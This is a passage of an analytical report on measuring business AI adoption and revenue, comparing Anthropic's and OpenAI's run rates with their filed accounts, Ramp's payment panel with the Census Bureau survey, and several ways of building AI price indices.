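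In April 2026, Albergotti's source estimated that OpenAI would add up to $8 billion a year to its run rate if it switched to gross revenue. If OpenAI received 20 cents on the dollar from all sales through partners, $8 billion would correspond to about $10 billion of those sales, of which OpenAI counted $2 billion. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances estimated that Anthropic's revenue would fall by 6% to 10% if it switched to net.

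Applying the two estimates to the run rates reported in the summer of 2026 gives a fairer comparison:

| Method | Anthropic, end of July | OpenAI, August |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reports it | $65 billion | $40 billion |
| Both gross | $65 billion | Up to $48 billion |
| Both net | $58.5 billion to $61 billion | $40 billion |

Anthropic was ahead under all of these methods. The $8 billion figure dates from April, but Anthropic would still have led by about $12 billion if that figure had grown in step with OpenAI's run rate, to nearly $13 billion. In April, however, the ranking depended on the method. Anthropic had just announced $30 billion, and OpenAI's latest reported run rate was $25 billion, or up to $33 billion on a gross basis.

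A third figure, also $8 billion, is easy to confuse with Albergotti's. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in a memo that Anthropic was overstating its run rate by about $8 billion, Gizmodo reported. That is 27% of a $30 billion run rate, far more than the lower estimate of 6% to 10%. Cloud providers would have to keep, for example, half the price on more than half of Anthropic's sales, a very large commission for a reseller. Neither source is neutral, since Dresser was describing a competitor and the lower estimate comes from someone close to Anthropic. But the lower estimate is easier to believe because it requires much more ordinary terms, such as a 25% commission on a third of sales.

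### Anthropic's run rates compared with its accounts

Anthropic's filing made it possible to check its earlier run rates. Willison collected the company's own announcements up to May. The $19 billion figure comes from the technology news site The Information. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn* attributes the $65 billion figure to a person familiar with the company's finances, whom Reuters cited.

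| Date | Run rate | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Company announcement |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | Company announcement |
| End of February | Over $19 billion | News report |
| April 6 | Over $30 billion | Company announcement |
| May | Over $47 billion | Company announcement |
| End of July | Over $65 billion | Unnamed source |
| October 31 | About $81 billion | Stock market filing |

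We can estimate quarterly revenue from these figures by assuming that the run rate grew exponentially between each pair of dates. The average run rate between two figures R₁ and R₂ is (R₂ − R₁) ÷ ln(R₂ ÷ R₁), where ln is the natural logarithm. For example, the run rate rose from $9 billion on December 31 to $14 billion on February 12, and averaged $11.3 billion. Revenue over those 43 days should therefore have been $11.3 billion × 43 ÷ 365, or about $1.3 billion.

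Repeating this for every period gives the estimates in the third column below. Anthropic announced on May 28 that it had passed $47 billion "earlier this month", so the calculation uses May 15 as the date. The recognized revenue figures come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and from the earlier article on the first filing.

| Quarter of 2026 | Recognized revenue | Estimate from announced dates | Estimate with dates moved back two weeks |
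|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.731 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Second | $11.555 billion | $11.1 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Third | $16.956 billion | $16.9 billion | $17.6 billion |

With the announced dates, the estimate is 15% too low in the first quarter, 4% too low in the second and almost exact in the third. Most of the first-quarter error comes from the 28-day window. A run rate dated February 12 averages sales from the previous four weeks, so it reflects the level around the end of January. This two-week lag matters little when growth is slow, but Anthropic's run rate roughly tripled during the first quarter, growing almost 20% every two weeks. Moving every date back by two weeks brings the first-quarter estimate to within 2% of the accounts.

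The same correction makes the second-quarter estimate 5% too high. Part of the error may come from the date assigned to the May figure. Without the two-week correction, placing the $47 billion on May 1 gives $11.7 billion for the quarter, while placing it on May 28 gives $10.5 billion. The estimate could also be off because it assumes steady growth over the long gap between the May and July figures. If growth slowed in June and picked up in July, second-quarter revenue would have been lower. With the corrected dates, a run rate of $50 billion at the end of June would bring the estimate down to $11.5 billion, very close to the accounts. The $50 billion is a guess, but a plausible one, since Fortune (2026) reported on June 1 that Anthropic had told investors to expect a run rate above $50 billion by the end of the following month.

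Over the nine months, the total calculated from the announced dates is 4% below the accounts, and the total from the corrected dates is 4% above them. A simpler check also shows that the run rates and accounts roughly agree. Four times the third quarter's revenue is $67.8 billion, which approximates the run rate in mid-August. Interpolating between the July and October run rates gives about $67 billion for that date. Ehsan notes that the annualized figure is below $81 billion because the two cover different periods, and the interpolation supports this explanation.

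So Anthropic's run rates accurately reflected its recognized revenue. This doesn't settle the argument over gross and net revenue, because the run rates and the accounts both use the gross method, and comparing them wouldn't reveal an overstatement in both. The accounts for the nine months are also unaudited.

The leaked revenue figures were also close to the filed ones. In May, Kwok's *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story* put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, less than 2% above the filed figure. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* gave a preliminary second-quarter figure of "more than $11.5 billion", and the accounts show $11.555 billion. Albergotti had warned in April that such numbers hardly ever match what companies report once they go public. These leaks may have been more accurate than usual because they came within months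 of the filing, when Anthropic was already preparing its accounts for investors.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's figures allow only a rougher check. The company filed confidentially for a listing and by August was looking at 2027 for its stock market debut, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The best figure for its 2025 revenue is $13.07 billion. It comes from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

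OpenAI often calls its run rate annual recurring revenue, or ARR. Software companies usually use that term for revenue from subscriptions that customers have committed to. The Information reports that OpenAI multiplies its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, and that total would include one-time purchases and usage that may not recur.

By this measure, OpenAI grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*. If these were year-end figures and growth was steady, revenue for 2025 would have been about $11.6 billion, 11% less than the audited figure. Faster growth early in the year could explain the difference, as it does for Anthropic.

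Interpolating between OpenAI's run rates of $20 billion at the end of December, $25 billion at the end of February and $40 billion in early August gives estimated revenue of $5.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports $5.7 billion. Allowing for the four-week window raises the estimate to $6.1 billion, slightly further from the reported figure. An error of this size is not a sign of exaggeration, because the estimate relies on only three rounded run rates.

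A run rate of $40 billion corresponds to about $10 billion a quarter, so OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was probably close to that. Because this estimate is derived from the run rate, it can't be used to test the run rate.

### Choosing when to publish

A private company can choose when to publish its run rate, and it has a strong incentive to pick a good month. This selective disclosure can mislead even if every published number is correct.

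Suppose Dogwood's run rate rises by 30% in every odd month and stays flat in even months. At the end of each odd month, the company announces its run rate and that month's growth. Readers hear of 30% growth each time, although the average is only 14% a month. They can correct this by calculating growth from the levels and dates of successive announcements instead of using the announced rate. But if growth then stops, Dogwood may stop making announcements, in which case no published figure would show the slowdown and journalists would go on quoting the last good one.

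The pattern of Anthropic's disclosures partly fits this concern. Two of its announcements accompanied fundraising rounds, and one accompanied an expanded partnership with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. They came during a period of rapid growth, when the run rate rose by about 55% a month between February 12 and April 6 and by about 42% a month from then until mid-May. Growth then slowed to about 14% a month up to the end of July and 7.5% a month from August to October. The July figure came from an unnamed source, and the October figure came from the stock market filing.

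Another explanation for the silence is that US securities law restricts what a company may say in public while it prepares to sell shares, and Anthropic confidentially submitted its filing on June 1. Growth also slowed from a pace that no company could keep up for long. The timing alone therefore can't show that Anthropic was hiding anything, but a forecast that extended the spring's growth rate into the summer would have been badly wrong.

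The filing showed that quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In the later version, which included the October run rate, the company also warned that run-rate growth would slow further, possibly sharply. A company with no duty to publish would have had little reason to disclose either.

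OpenAI's disclosures show how vague a selective figure can be. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in late July that the month's annualized recurring revenue was already higher than the second-quarter total. Taken literally, this means almost nothing, because any company with steady sales has annualized revenue four times its quarterly total. Friar presumably meant that OpenAI had added more annualized revenue in July than in the whole second quarter. That would be impressive, but outsiders can't use it to estimate revenue or growth without the two amounts.

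Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). US rules require listed companies to report results every quarter, so Anthropic must now publish its results whether they are good or bad. It can still decide whether to publish a run rate between those reports.

### The skeptics' case

Some critics doubted that Anthropic's revenue was as large as it announced. Willison notes that Zitron was extremely skeptical of the $30 billion run rate in April. In the same month, Dresser's memo called the figure "inflated", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Outsiders could not see how the companies calculated their figures, so suspicion was easy to justify. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* makes this point about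 private companies' recurring revenue in general, and adds that OpenAI's figures did not quite meet the standard for a public company either.

Willison replies that Anthropic published its run rates when it announced fundraising rounds. Lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud, and Anthropic knew its real numbers would come out when it filed for a stock market listing. This was a good argument when he made it in May, and the filing has since supported it. A run rate of $30 billion in early April fits second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion, and a much lower one would not.

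The threat of a fraud case protects investors from false figures much more than from flattering ones. Accounting rules don't define a run rate, so each company can choose its own formula. A private company can also legally announce only its best months, provided that what it says is true and not misleading. Even a stock market filing carries no official guarantee. The front page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy or adequacy.

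Another objection is that, even if the figures are accurate, some of the revenue comes from the AI companies' investors. About 9% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, according to capefearadvisors. When an investor buys an AI company's products, some of the money it invested returns as revenue. The investor may need the products, but such sales are weaker evidence of demand than sales to unconnected firms. At 9% of the total, these sales can't account for much of OpenAI's growth.

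The most serious doubt is whether the revenue will last. Kwok argued in May that inferring durable demand from Anthropic's growth would be dangerous, and pointed to early signs that companies were tiring of AI. The accounts support part of this concern. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic has committed to buying enormous amounts of computing power while its customers can leave at any time. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future revenue, according to Sacra. Anthropic would earn that much in about eleven weeks at the third quarter's pace.

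## Where the sources agree and where they clash

Ramp's panel can be compared with both the Census Bureau's survey and the AI companies' revenue. Like the survey, it gives an adoption rate for American firms, and the payments Ramp's customers make to AI companies are part of those companies' revenue.

### The same sectors at about the same time

Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) shows that 50.4% of firms on Ramp paid for AI in March 2026, while 18.9% of firms in the Census survey used it. If the gap arose only because Ramp has proportionally more software companies and fewer restaurants than the economy as a whole, it would disappear within each sector.

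It doesn't, although the dates need care. Ramp's September rate for information firms is twice the U.S. Census Bureau's, but the Census figure is from early May. Comparing the two would give Ramp more than four months of extra growth, so the table uses earlier Ramp figures:

| Sector | Ramp | Census survey | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 50.4% (March 2026) | 18.9% (March 2026) | 31.5 | 4.4 |
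| Information | 77% (March 2026) | 39.7% (May 2026) | 37 | 5.1 |
| Finance and insurance | 68% (March 2026) | 33.9% (May 2026) | 34 | 4.1 |
| Manufacturing | 47% (December 2025) | 12.2% (late 2025) | 35 | 6.4 |
| Retail trade | 44% (March 2026) | About 14% (May 2026) | 30 | 4.8 |
| Accommodation and food | 28% (March 2026) | 8% (end of 2025) | 20 | 4.5 |

The manufacturing figure for December follows from Ramp's March rate of 52% and the five-point rise it reported since the previous quarter.

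If selection alone caused the gap between Ramp and the Census survey, the odds ratio would show how many times as likely adopters are as non-adopters to join Ramp. Among information firms on Ramp, 77 pay for AI for every 23 that don't, or 3.3 to 1. In the Census survey the odds are 0.66 to 1, so the odds ratio is about 5. The ratio stays between roughly 4 and 6 in every sector, even though Census adoption rates range from 8% to 40%. This suggests that the causes of the gap work in much the same way across the economy.

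The overall gap of 31.5 points combines the effect of Ramp's mix of sectors with the average gap within sectors. The smallest gap within a sector in the table is 20 points. If no other sector has a smaller gap, the mix can account for at most 11 or 12 points. It probably accounts for far fewer, because the other four gaps in the table are all 30 points or more.

Firm size explains about 5 points of the gap between the Ramp and Census rates. Ramp counts firms with up to 24 employees as small, those with 25 to 99 as medium-sized and the rest as large. Weighting its September rates by roughly the national mix of firm sizes (90% small, 8% medium-sized, 2% large) lowers the overall rate from 55.9% to 51.3%. Most of the gap remains within each size group. In August, 65.2% of large businesses on Ramp paid for AI, while the Census rates in the spring were 32% for firms with 100 to 249 employees and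 37% for those with 250 or more.

### Ramp's charge of undercounting

When Ramp launched its index in 2025, it said the government was "vastly underreporting AI adoption". It set out the full argument in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, after the Bureau had changed its question. Ramp says the old question's phrase about producing goods or services was economists' language, and so confusing that a software company might not know how to answer. It also says the question missed AI use in finance, sales and customer service.

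The Bureau's interviews with respondents support this. According to Bureau notes quoted by Ramp, some respondents thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer. Others answered no, then mentioned using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

Ramp was right that the old wording of the Census question lowered the reported adoption rate. The new wording raised the Census rate by about 7 points and had no effect on Ramp's index, which doesn't use survey answers. The gap between the two narrowed from about 35 points in October 2025 to 29 in December, so the old wording accounted for about a fifth of the original gap.

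An economist who worked on the survey told Ramp that they had opposed the change because the Bureau would have to start again and lose its record of growth from 2023 to 2025. That record was more useful than Ramp allowed, because it showed rapid growth even though the level was too low. By Allen's calculation, the official rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, although Ramp wrote that it "refused to budge".

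The best numerical support for a much higher American rate is the European ratio of AI use for any purpose to AI use in production. The St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to the old Census reading for October 2025 and got 45.4%, almost the same as Ramp's 44.8% for that month.

That match is weak evidence, because American firms may not divide their AI use as European firms do, and the Census Bureau found rates of only 18% to 23% when it asked more detailed questions.

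### Where the gap comes from

A second payment panel helps to divide up the gap. JPMorganChase found that 26.1% of small employers with its deposit accounts had ever paid for AI by December 2025. In the same month Ramp's rate was 46.6% and the Census rate 17.8%. Small businesses on Ramp were about 6 points below its overall rate in September 2026, and if the same was true in December, their rate was about 41%. That gives a chain of comparisons from Ramp's figure down to the Census figure:

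| Step | Rates compared | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Firm size | All firms on Ramp and small firms on Ramp | About 6 |
| Other traits of the customers, and what each payment company can see | Small firms on Ramp and small employers at JPMorganChase | About 15 |
| Paying for AI compared with reporting its use | Small employers at JPMorganChase and firms in the Census survey | About 8 |

The middle step is the largest and the hardest to break down. Firm age and funding explain part of it, since new companies and those with venture capital buy more AI. Software start-ups make up less than 10% of Ramp's customers, so even if all of them paid for AI, leaving them out would lower the December index by no more than 6 points. The rest must come from less visible traits, such as an owner's taste for new software, or from purchases that Ramp recognizes on an invoice and the bank misses. The bank also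 counts firms that paid once and stopped, which raises its figure and narrows the gap. The effect of Ramp's unusual customers could therefore exceed 15 points.

The last step mixes several causes:

- The Census question covers only two weeks. If a time limit lowers the rate among firms as much as a one-week limit does among workers, removing it would add at most 3 points.
- Leaving out the firms that answer "do not know" adds about 2 points.
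- Mistaken "no" answers from respondents, and lapsed customers at the bank, would account for the remaining 3 points or so.

Mistaken answers are probably more common than those 3 points suggest, because free use of AI raises the Census rate but not the bank's. Even so, unaware respondents are unlikely to explain much of the gap with Ramp, since most American firms have only a few employees and the person who answers the survey often pays the bills too.

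The Census figure is therefore probably a few points too low. A reasonable estimate is that 20% to 26% of employers were using AI at the end of 2025. The lower end leaves out the "do not know" answers, and the upper end is JPMorganChase's rate. Ramp's 46.6% is a fair description of its own customers, but it is about twice the rate the evidence supports for American employers in general.

### Where they agree

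Ramp and the Census Bureau rank industries similarly by AI use, with information first, finance second, and accommodation and food near the bottom. The FRED Blog finds that adoption in Ramp's data is spreading fastest among medium-sized and large firms. Similarly, in the Census survey, only firms with at least 20 employees showed a significant increase in AI use between December and May.

Ramp's index and the Census survey agree less well on the timing of growth. If adopters were always four times as likely as non-adopters to be Ramp customers, the Census readings would imply a rise in Ramp's index of about 4 points from November 2025 to the spring and about 7 points from then to the autumn. The index rose by 5.6 points from November to April and by 6.2 points from April to October. In September, Ramp described new adoption as decelerating, while the Census rate was still climbing by about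 a point a month. Over the same period, the Bureau began a new annual sample and Ramp added many customers, so the disagreement may reflect those changes rather than anything firms did.

Payment data can continue when government surveys are interrupted. A 44-day government shutdown in autumn 2025 left the Census series without new readings after September, as Ramp noted at the time, but Ramp's monthly figures continued.

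The sources also agree on the typical firm's spending. More than half of the firms surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) planned to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026. The median paying firm on Ramp spent $15.70 per employee in September, a rate of $188 a year. The sources differ more on the heaviest spenders. The top 10% of firms in the Atlanta Fed's survey planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee, while the median firm within Ramp's top 10% was spending at a rate of nearly $9,800 a year. Some gap is expected because the first figure is the minimum for its group and the second is a median, but this gap is large enough to suggest that Ramp has unusually heavy spenders.

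### The "Cracks in the AI Thesis" reports

In the spring of 2026, AI spending through Ramp was growing very fast. The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* reported that spending among the heaviest users grew 14.1% in one month. By August, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, had become wary.

The first *Cracks in the AI Thesis* report used July data on what firms were buying. One month after Anthropic released Fable 5, then the best model on the market, the model made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. Ramp concluded that Fable 5 had shown the upper limit of what businesses would pay. That was a strong conclusion to draw from one month of data on one model. The report also noted that spending itself was still rising.

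The second report, on September 9, contained the first sign of a fall, the 9.7% drop in August among the top 1% of paying firms. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) quoted Kharazian as saying that "multiple metrics" were starting to move in a negative direction. Ramp's two main explanations were that engineers take holidays in August and that AI companies had cut their prices.

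Ramp named contract sizes and customer retention as the measures that would change its mind in *Are we in an AI bubble?*, from the autumn of 2025. The later *Cracks* reports relied instead on prices, choice of models and the spending of a few hundred firms. Those may be better measures, but choosing them afterward makes it easier to find a worrying one.

The August fall has survived revision, although the amounts changed greatly:

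| Month in 2026 | First published | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| July | $7,400 | $7,976, then $9,873 |
| August | $7,205 | $8,568 |
| September | $9,568 | About $9,400 |
| October | $10,200 | None yet |

The last July figure, from SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), is a third higher than the first. Kharazian reported a 9% rise to $10,200 in October, which implies that the September figure was also revised. Economists call each published version of a series a vintage, and changes are meaningful only within one vintage. The first figures for July and August show a fall of 3%, while the later vintage shows a fall of 13%.

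Spending by this group then recovered to above its July level by October. Total AI spending on Ramp also reached a new peak in October, but it was only 1.65% higher than in September. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026) puts growth at 1.5% across August and September, after 42% in July. SnipVote publishes AI-written summaries of news stories, and this one is based on a TechCrunch story. One summary describes the growth figure as AI spending and another as spending on tokens, so it is unclear exactly which spending it covers.

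### How a quarter can grow with no growth inside it

Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and, as Nolan reported, by 47% in the third. These figures seem to contradict the talk of a stall. But quarterly growth compares a quarter's average level with the previous quarter's average, so it includes growth that happened before the new quarter began (the carry-over effect).

Suppose a company's monthly revenue rises quickly in the second quarter and then stops growing altogether:

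| Quarter | First month | Second month | Third month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $3.00 billion | $3.80 billion | $4.75 billion | $11.55 billion |
| Third | $4.75 billion | $4.75 billion | $4.75 billion | $14.25 billion |

Revenue in the third quarter is 23% higher, although it did not rise in any month of that quarter. The general formula is:

carry-over = (3 × revenue in the quarter's last month) ÷ (revenue for the whole quarter) − 1

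Anthropic doesn't publish monthly revenue, but the invented company's second-quarter total is almost the same as Anthropic's. If Anthropic's sales followed the same path up to June, about half of its 47% growth was carry-over. If June was weaker than in the example, less of the growth was carry-over and more of it came in July.

Anthropic's annualized run rate was about $65 billion at the end of July. If sales had been at that level throughout July, August and September, revenue for the quarter would have been $16.4 billion, 42% more than in the second quarter. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion, an increase of 47%, which is compatible with very little growth after July.

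### Whether the panel caught the turn

The same figures give an estimate for the rest of the quarter. A run rate at the end of July mostly reflects sales during July, so July's revenue would be about $5.5 billion. That leaves $11.4 billion for August and September, equivalent to $68 billion a year. Average monthly sales in those two months were therefore only about 5% above July's, which implies growth of roughly 3.5% a month. SaaStr estimates 3% to 4% using a slightly simpler method.

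This estimate is sensitive to dates. If the level had been $65 billion on July 31 itself, the accounts would fit steady growth of about 7.5% a month. But Anthropic's formula uses the previous 28 days of usage, so the lower estimate is more likely. Either way, growth was much slower than the 14% a month between mid-May and the end of July.

The panel did well on timing. On September 9, Ramp reported weaker spending, nearly eight weeks before Anthropic's third-quarter results became public on November 2. The panel's strong July is also consistent with OpenAI's statement, reported by Roytburg, that its revenue from businesses grew by 32% from June to July.

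How well Ramp's data match the accounts on the size of the change depends on which figure one uses. Total spending grew 1.5% across August and September, close to what the accounts suggest for Anthropic. The 10% to 13% fall among top spenders was much too pessimistic a guide to revenue, which did not fall. Press coverage concentrated on that second figure because 1% of firms on Ramp account for 80% of spending on the two companies. SaaStr goes further, writing that a few hundred companies produce most of the leading labs' revenue. Ramp's top 1% of paying firms is about 475 companies, but Anthropic's prospectus attributes 74% of its revenue to more than 11,900 customers, most of which are therefore outside Ramp's top group.

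The panel did worse in October. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of that month, about 18% above the average for August and September. Kharazian's monthly figure for token spending on Anthropic rose by only 0.5%. Ramp's weekly data imply a rise of about 28% between late September and late October, because total token spending grew by 8.9% and Anthropic's share of it jumped. Anthropic's actual growth was between these two readings, and someone using only the panel could not have known which to believe.

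Earlier dips in Ramp's adoption rate had also been false alarms. The rate dipped in June 2025 and then rose by two points in July, as Kharazian reported. It dipped again that September before growth resumed. A single weak month in Ramp's data is therefore a reason to look at other evidence, but it isn't enough to establish a change in trend.

The causes of the slowdown are also less certain than the coverage implied. SaaStr argues that summer holidays cannot explain it. Anthropic added $5.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second, and a holiday lull would have to be about 2.5 times as large as December's to account for the difference. That is a good argument against holidays as the whole explanation for Anthropic's slowdown. It applies less well to the dip among Ramp's top spenders, which was largely over by September, as one would expect if engineers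 had been away.

SaaStr favors price cuts as the main cause of the growth shortfall it describes. According to Nolan, lower prices and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise third-quarter growth from 47% to 52%, closing only about 40% of the shortfall.

Anthropic's next results will also include a large carry-over. If its sales stayed at October's level through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20.4 billion, up 20% on the third quarter. That 20% would not be evidence of continuing growth, and payment data could show weeks before the results that sales had stayed flat.

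### Which company is ahead

Ramp's panel has been good at showing the direction of competition between vendors. Ramp suggested in its spring report that Anthropic could soon overtake OpenAI, which still led by 35.2% to 30.6%. Axios reported in May that Anthropic was receiving more than 73% of spending by first-time buyers on Ramp. OpenAI had said it was on pace to earn more than Anthropic in 2026, but by August its reported run rate was well behind Anthropic's.

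The number of customers on Ramp is a weaker guide to the size of Anthropic's lead, because it doesn't reflect how much each customer spends. In September, Anthropic had about 8% more customers on Ramp than OpenAI. Based on summer run rates, its revenue was more than 60% higher, or about 35% higher if OpenAI's sales through partners are counted in full.

Token spending comes closer, though it fluctuates a lot. Anthropic received 54% of what Ramp's token customers spent on Anthropic and OpenAI in late September, and 63% in late October. Its share of the two companies' combined revenue run rates in the summer was between 58% and 62%, depending on the accounting. Those run rates include revenue from consumers, among whom OpenAI is much stronger, so Anthropic's share of business revenue was presumably higher.

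The sources are therefore useful for different purposes:

| Source | Level | Trend | Turning point | Vendor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp's adoption rate | Poor for firms in general, since its customers are unusual | Fair over a year | Poor, with two brief dips in 2025 | Good for direction, poor for size of lead |
| Ramp's spending figures | Good for the typical paying firm, poor for national totals | Fair, but with large revisions | Early in August 2026, unreliable on size and in October | Fair, but erratic from week to week |
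| Census survey | Best available, probably a few points low | Good since November 2025, with a break before that | Slow, because small changes need several readings to confirm | None |
| Run rates | Good for a company's current sales, no use for adoption | Good if the company publishes regularly | Fair, but the company chooses when to publish | Fair after adjusting for gross and net revenue |
| Recognized revenue | Best for a company's past sales, no use for adoption | Good, but only quarterly | Late, and blurred by carry-over | Good where both companies file accounts on the same basis |

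## Why spending is a poor measure of use

A company's AI bill is the price it pays multiplied by the amount it buys. When prices fall quickly, the bill can shrink even as the company uses more AI. Payment data alone cannot separate changes in price from changes in amount, but usage records can.

When companies buy AI by usage, the quantity they buy is measured in tokens. Providers charge for both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. They usually quote prices per million tokens, which average about 750,000 English words.

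### One month of token data

Between the week ending September 25, 2026 and the week ending October 23, customers of Ramp's token-tracking product increased their token use by 37.1% but their spending on tokens by only 8.9%. The average price they paid per token therefore fell by about 21% (1.089 / 1.371 = 0.794).

Ramp also publishes each vendor's share of spending and volume, which allows the same calculation for Anthropic and OpenAI:

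| Vendor | Spending | Volume | Price change implied | Price change Ramp reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | +8.9% | +37.1% | −21% | None |
| Anthropic and OpenAI together | +9% | +38% | −21% | −26.8% |
| Anthropic | +28% | +46% | −12% | −15.7% |
| OpenAI | −14% | +27% | −32% | −42.4% |

Businesses spent about 14% less on OpenAI's tokens but used about 27% more of them. An analyst who saw only payment data would have concluded that use of OpenAI's models was shrinking.

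The last two columns don't match. A price fall of 26.8% and a volume rise of 37.1% would leave spending almost flat, but it rose by 8.9%. Ramp's price covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, while its totals cover every vendor, but the second row shows that this explains only about half a percentage point of the gap. The rest must come from Ramp's formula for calculating the price, which it doesn't publish. The formula may leave out some models, in which case a change in the mix of models would create a gap, or it may leave out charges that don't depend on tokens.

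Ramp doesn't say whether it compares the same firms in both weeks, so new customers may account for some of the extra volume. OpenAI's price was also unusually high in the starting week. Roytburg had reported it as 48 cents per million tokens on September 9, but it was 80 cents in the week ending September 25 and 46 cents four weeks later. Unless Ramp has revised the series, nearly all of OpenAI's 42% price fall reversed a rise from earlier in September. Roytburg describes similar temporary jumps in Anthropic's and OpenAI's average prices earlier in the year, when they released expensive models.

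### What an average price hides

The average price a firm pays per token can fall even when no model's price changes. Suppose a firm buys 10 million tokens from a model that costs $5 per million and 10 million from one that costs $1 per million, for a total of $60. The next month, at the same prices, it buys 5 million from the first and 35 million from the second, and again pays $60. Its volume has doubled, and its average price has halved from $3.00 to $1.50 per million.

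In 2026, list prices and buyers' choice of models changed at the same time. The average price in Ramp's data fell by 41% between its March peak and early September, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. OpenAI had cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. Meanwhile, the most advanced models' share of tokens dropped from 53% to 45% within about a month, and some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff. Ramp's average can't show how much of the fall came from each cause.

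Cached text also complicates the average price. An AI agent often rereads the same files at every step, and providers charge much less for text that their systems have kept from an earlier request. Suppose new text costs $1 per million tokens, cached text costs 10 cents, and an agent reads a 100,000-token set of files 20 times. Those 2 million tokens would cost $2 at the full price. With caching, the first reading costs 10 cents and the other 19 cost a cent each, for a total of 29 cents. The average price per token is about 85% lower, with no change in the price list.

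Caching probably explains why businesses paid much less for Anthropic's Fable 5 than the roughly $10 per million tokens that Ramp gave as its price. In Ramp's July figures, Fable accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11.4% of the spending on them, so it cost 1.9 times Anthropic's average per token. Roytburg's figures put that average at about $1.15 per million tokens at the start of August, which puts the price businesses paid for Fable at a little over $2. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of the spending, so its tokens cost slightly less than OpenAI's average.

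### Building a price index for AI

Statistical agencies normally deal with a changing mix by following the price of the same product over time. That works poorly for AI, because better models replace the old ones every few months. For computers, agencies often use hedonic methods, which estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic, such as memory or speed, and adjust prices when the characteristics improve. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) argues that these methods suit AI badly, because they need a stable list of measurable characteristics and AI tends to improve in jumps.

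Their own index, in a preliminary draft, uses the launch prices of leading models between March 2023 and March 2026. The price per token fell by 24.5% a year, with a margin of error wide enough to include a small rise. When they divide each price by the model's score on a capability scale, the fall is 38.5% a year.

Dividing by the score is hard to defend, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A model that scores 150 counts as 15% better than one that scores 130. If every score were 100 points lower, the same two models would score 50 and 30, and the first would count as 67% better. The size of the adjustment is also puzzling, because the draft's growth rates for the scale amount to roughly 10% a year, while the gap between the two price trends requires about 23%.

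The main alternative is to fix a level of performance and track the cheapest way to reach it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI, a research group, estimate that the cost of a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. (In AI, a benchmark is a standard test for models.)

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, reach a similar figure with a different method. They group models into tiers by capability, take the lowest price in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and link the monthly changes with a Fisher index like Stripe's. The price per token falls 35-fold a year. But newer models write longer answers to the same test questions, and the length grows about 2.2-fold a year, so the cost of an answer falls only 16-fold.

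These estimates depend heavily on the test. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level it held constant. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other research finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

### Why deflating by a benchmark price overstates useful work

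To deflate spending is to divide its growth by the change in price, which leaves an estimate of growth in quantity. If a company's AI bill doubles in a year, the four price measures give very different answers:

| Price measure | Fall in a year | Growth in quantity if the bill doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price per token (Bontadini and colleagues) | 24.5% | 2.6-fold |
| Launch price divided by capability score (Bontadini and colleagues) | 38.5% | 3.3-fold |
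| Cost of a given benchmark score (Epoch AI) | About 92% | 26-fold |
| Cheapest model in each tier, adjusted for longer answers (Korinek and McKelvey) | About 94% | 32-fold |

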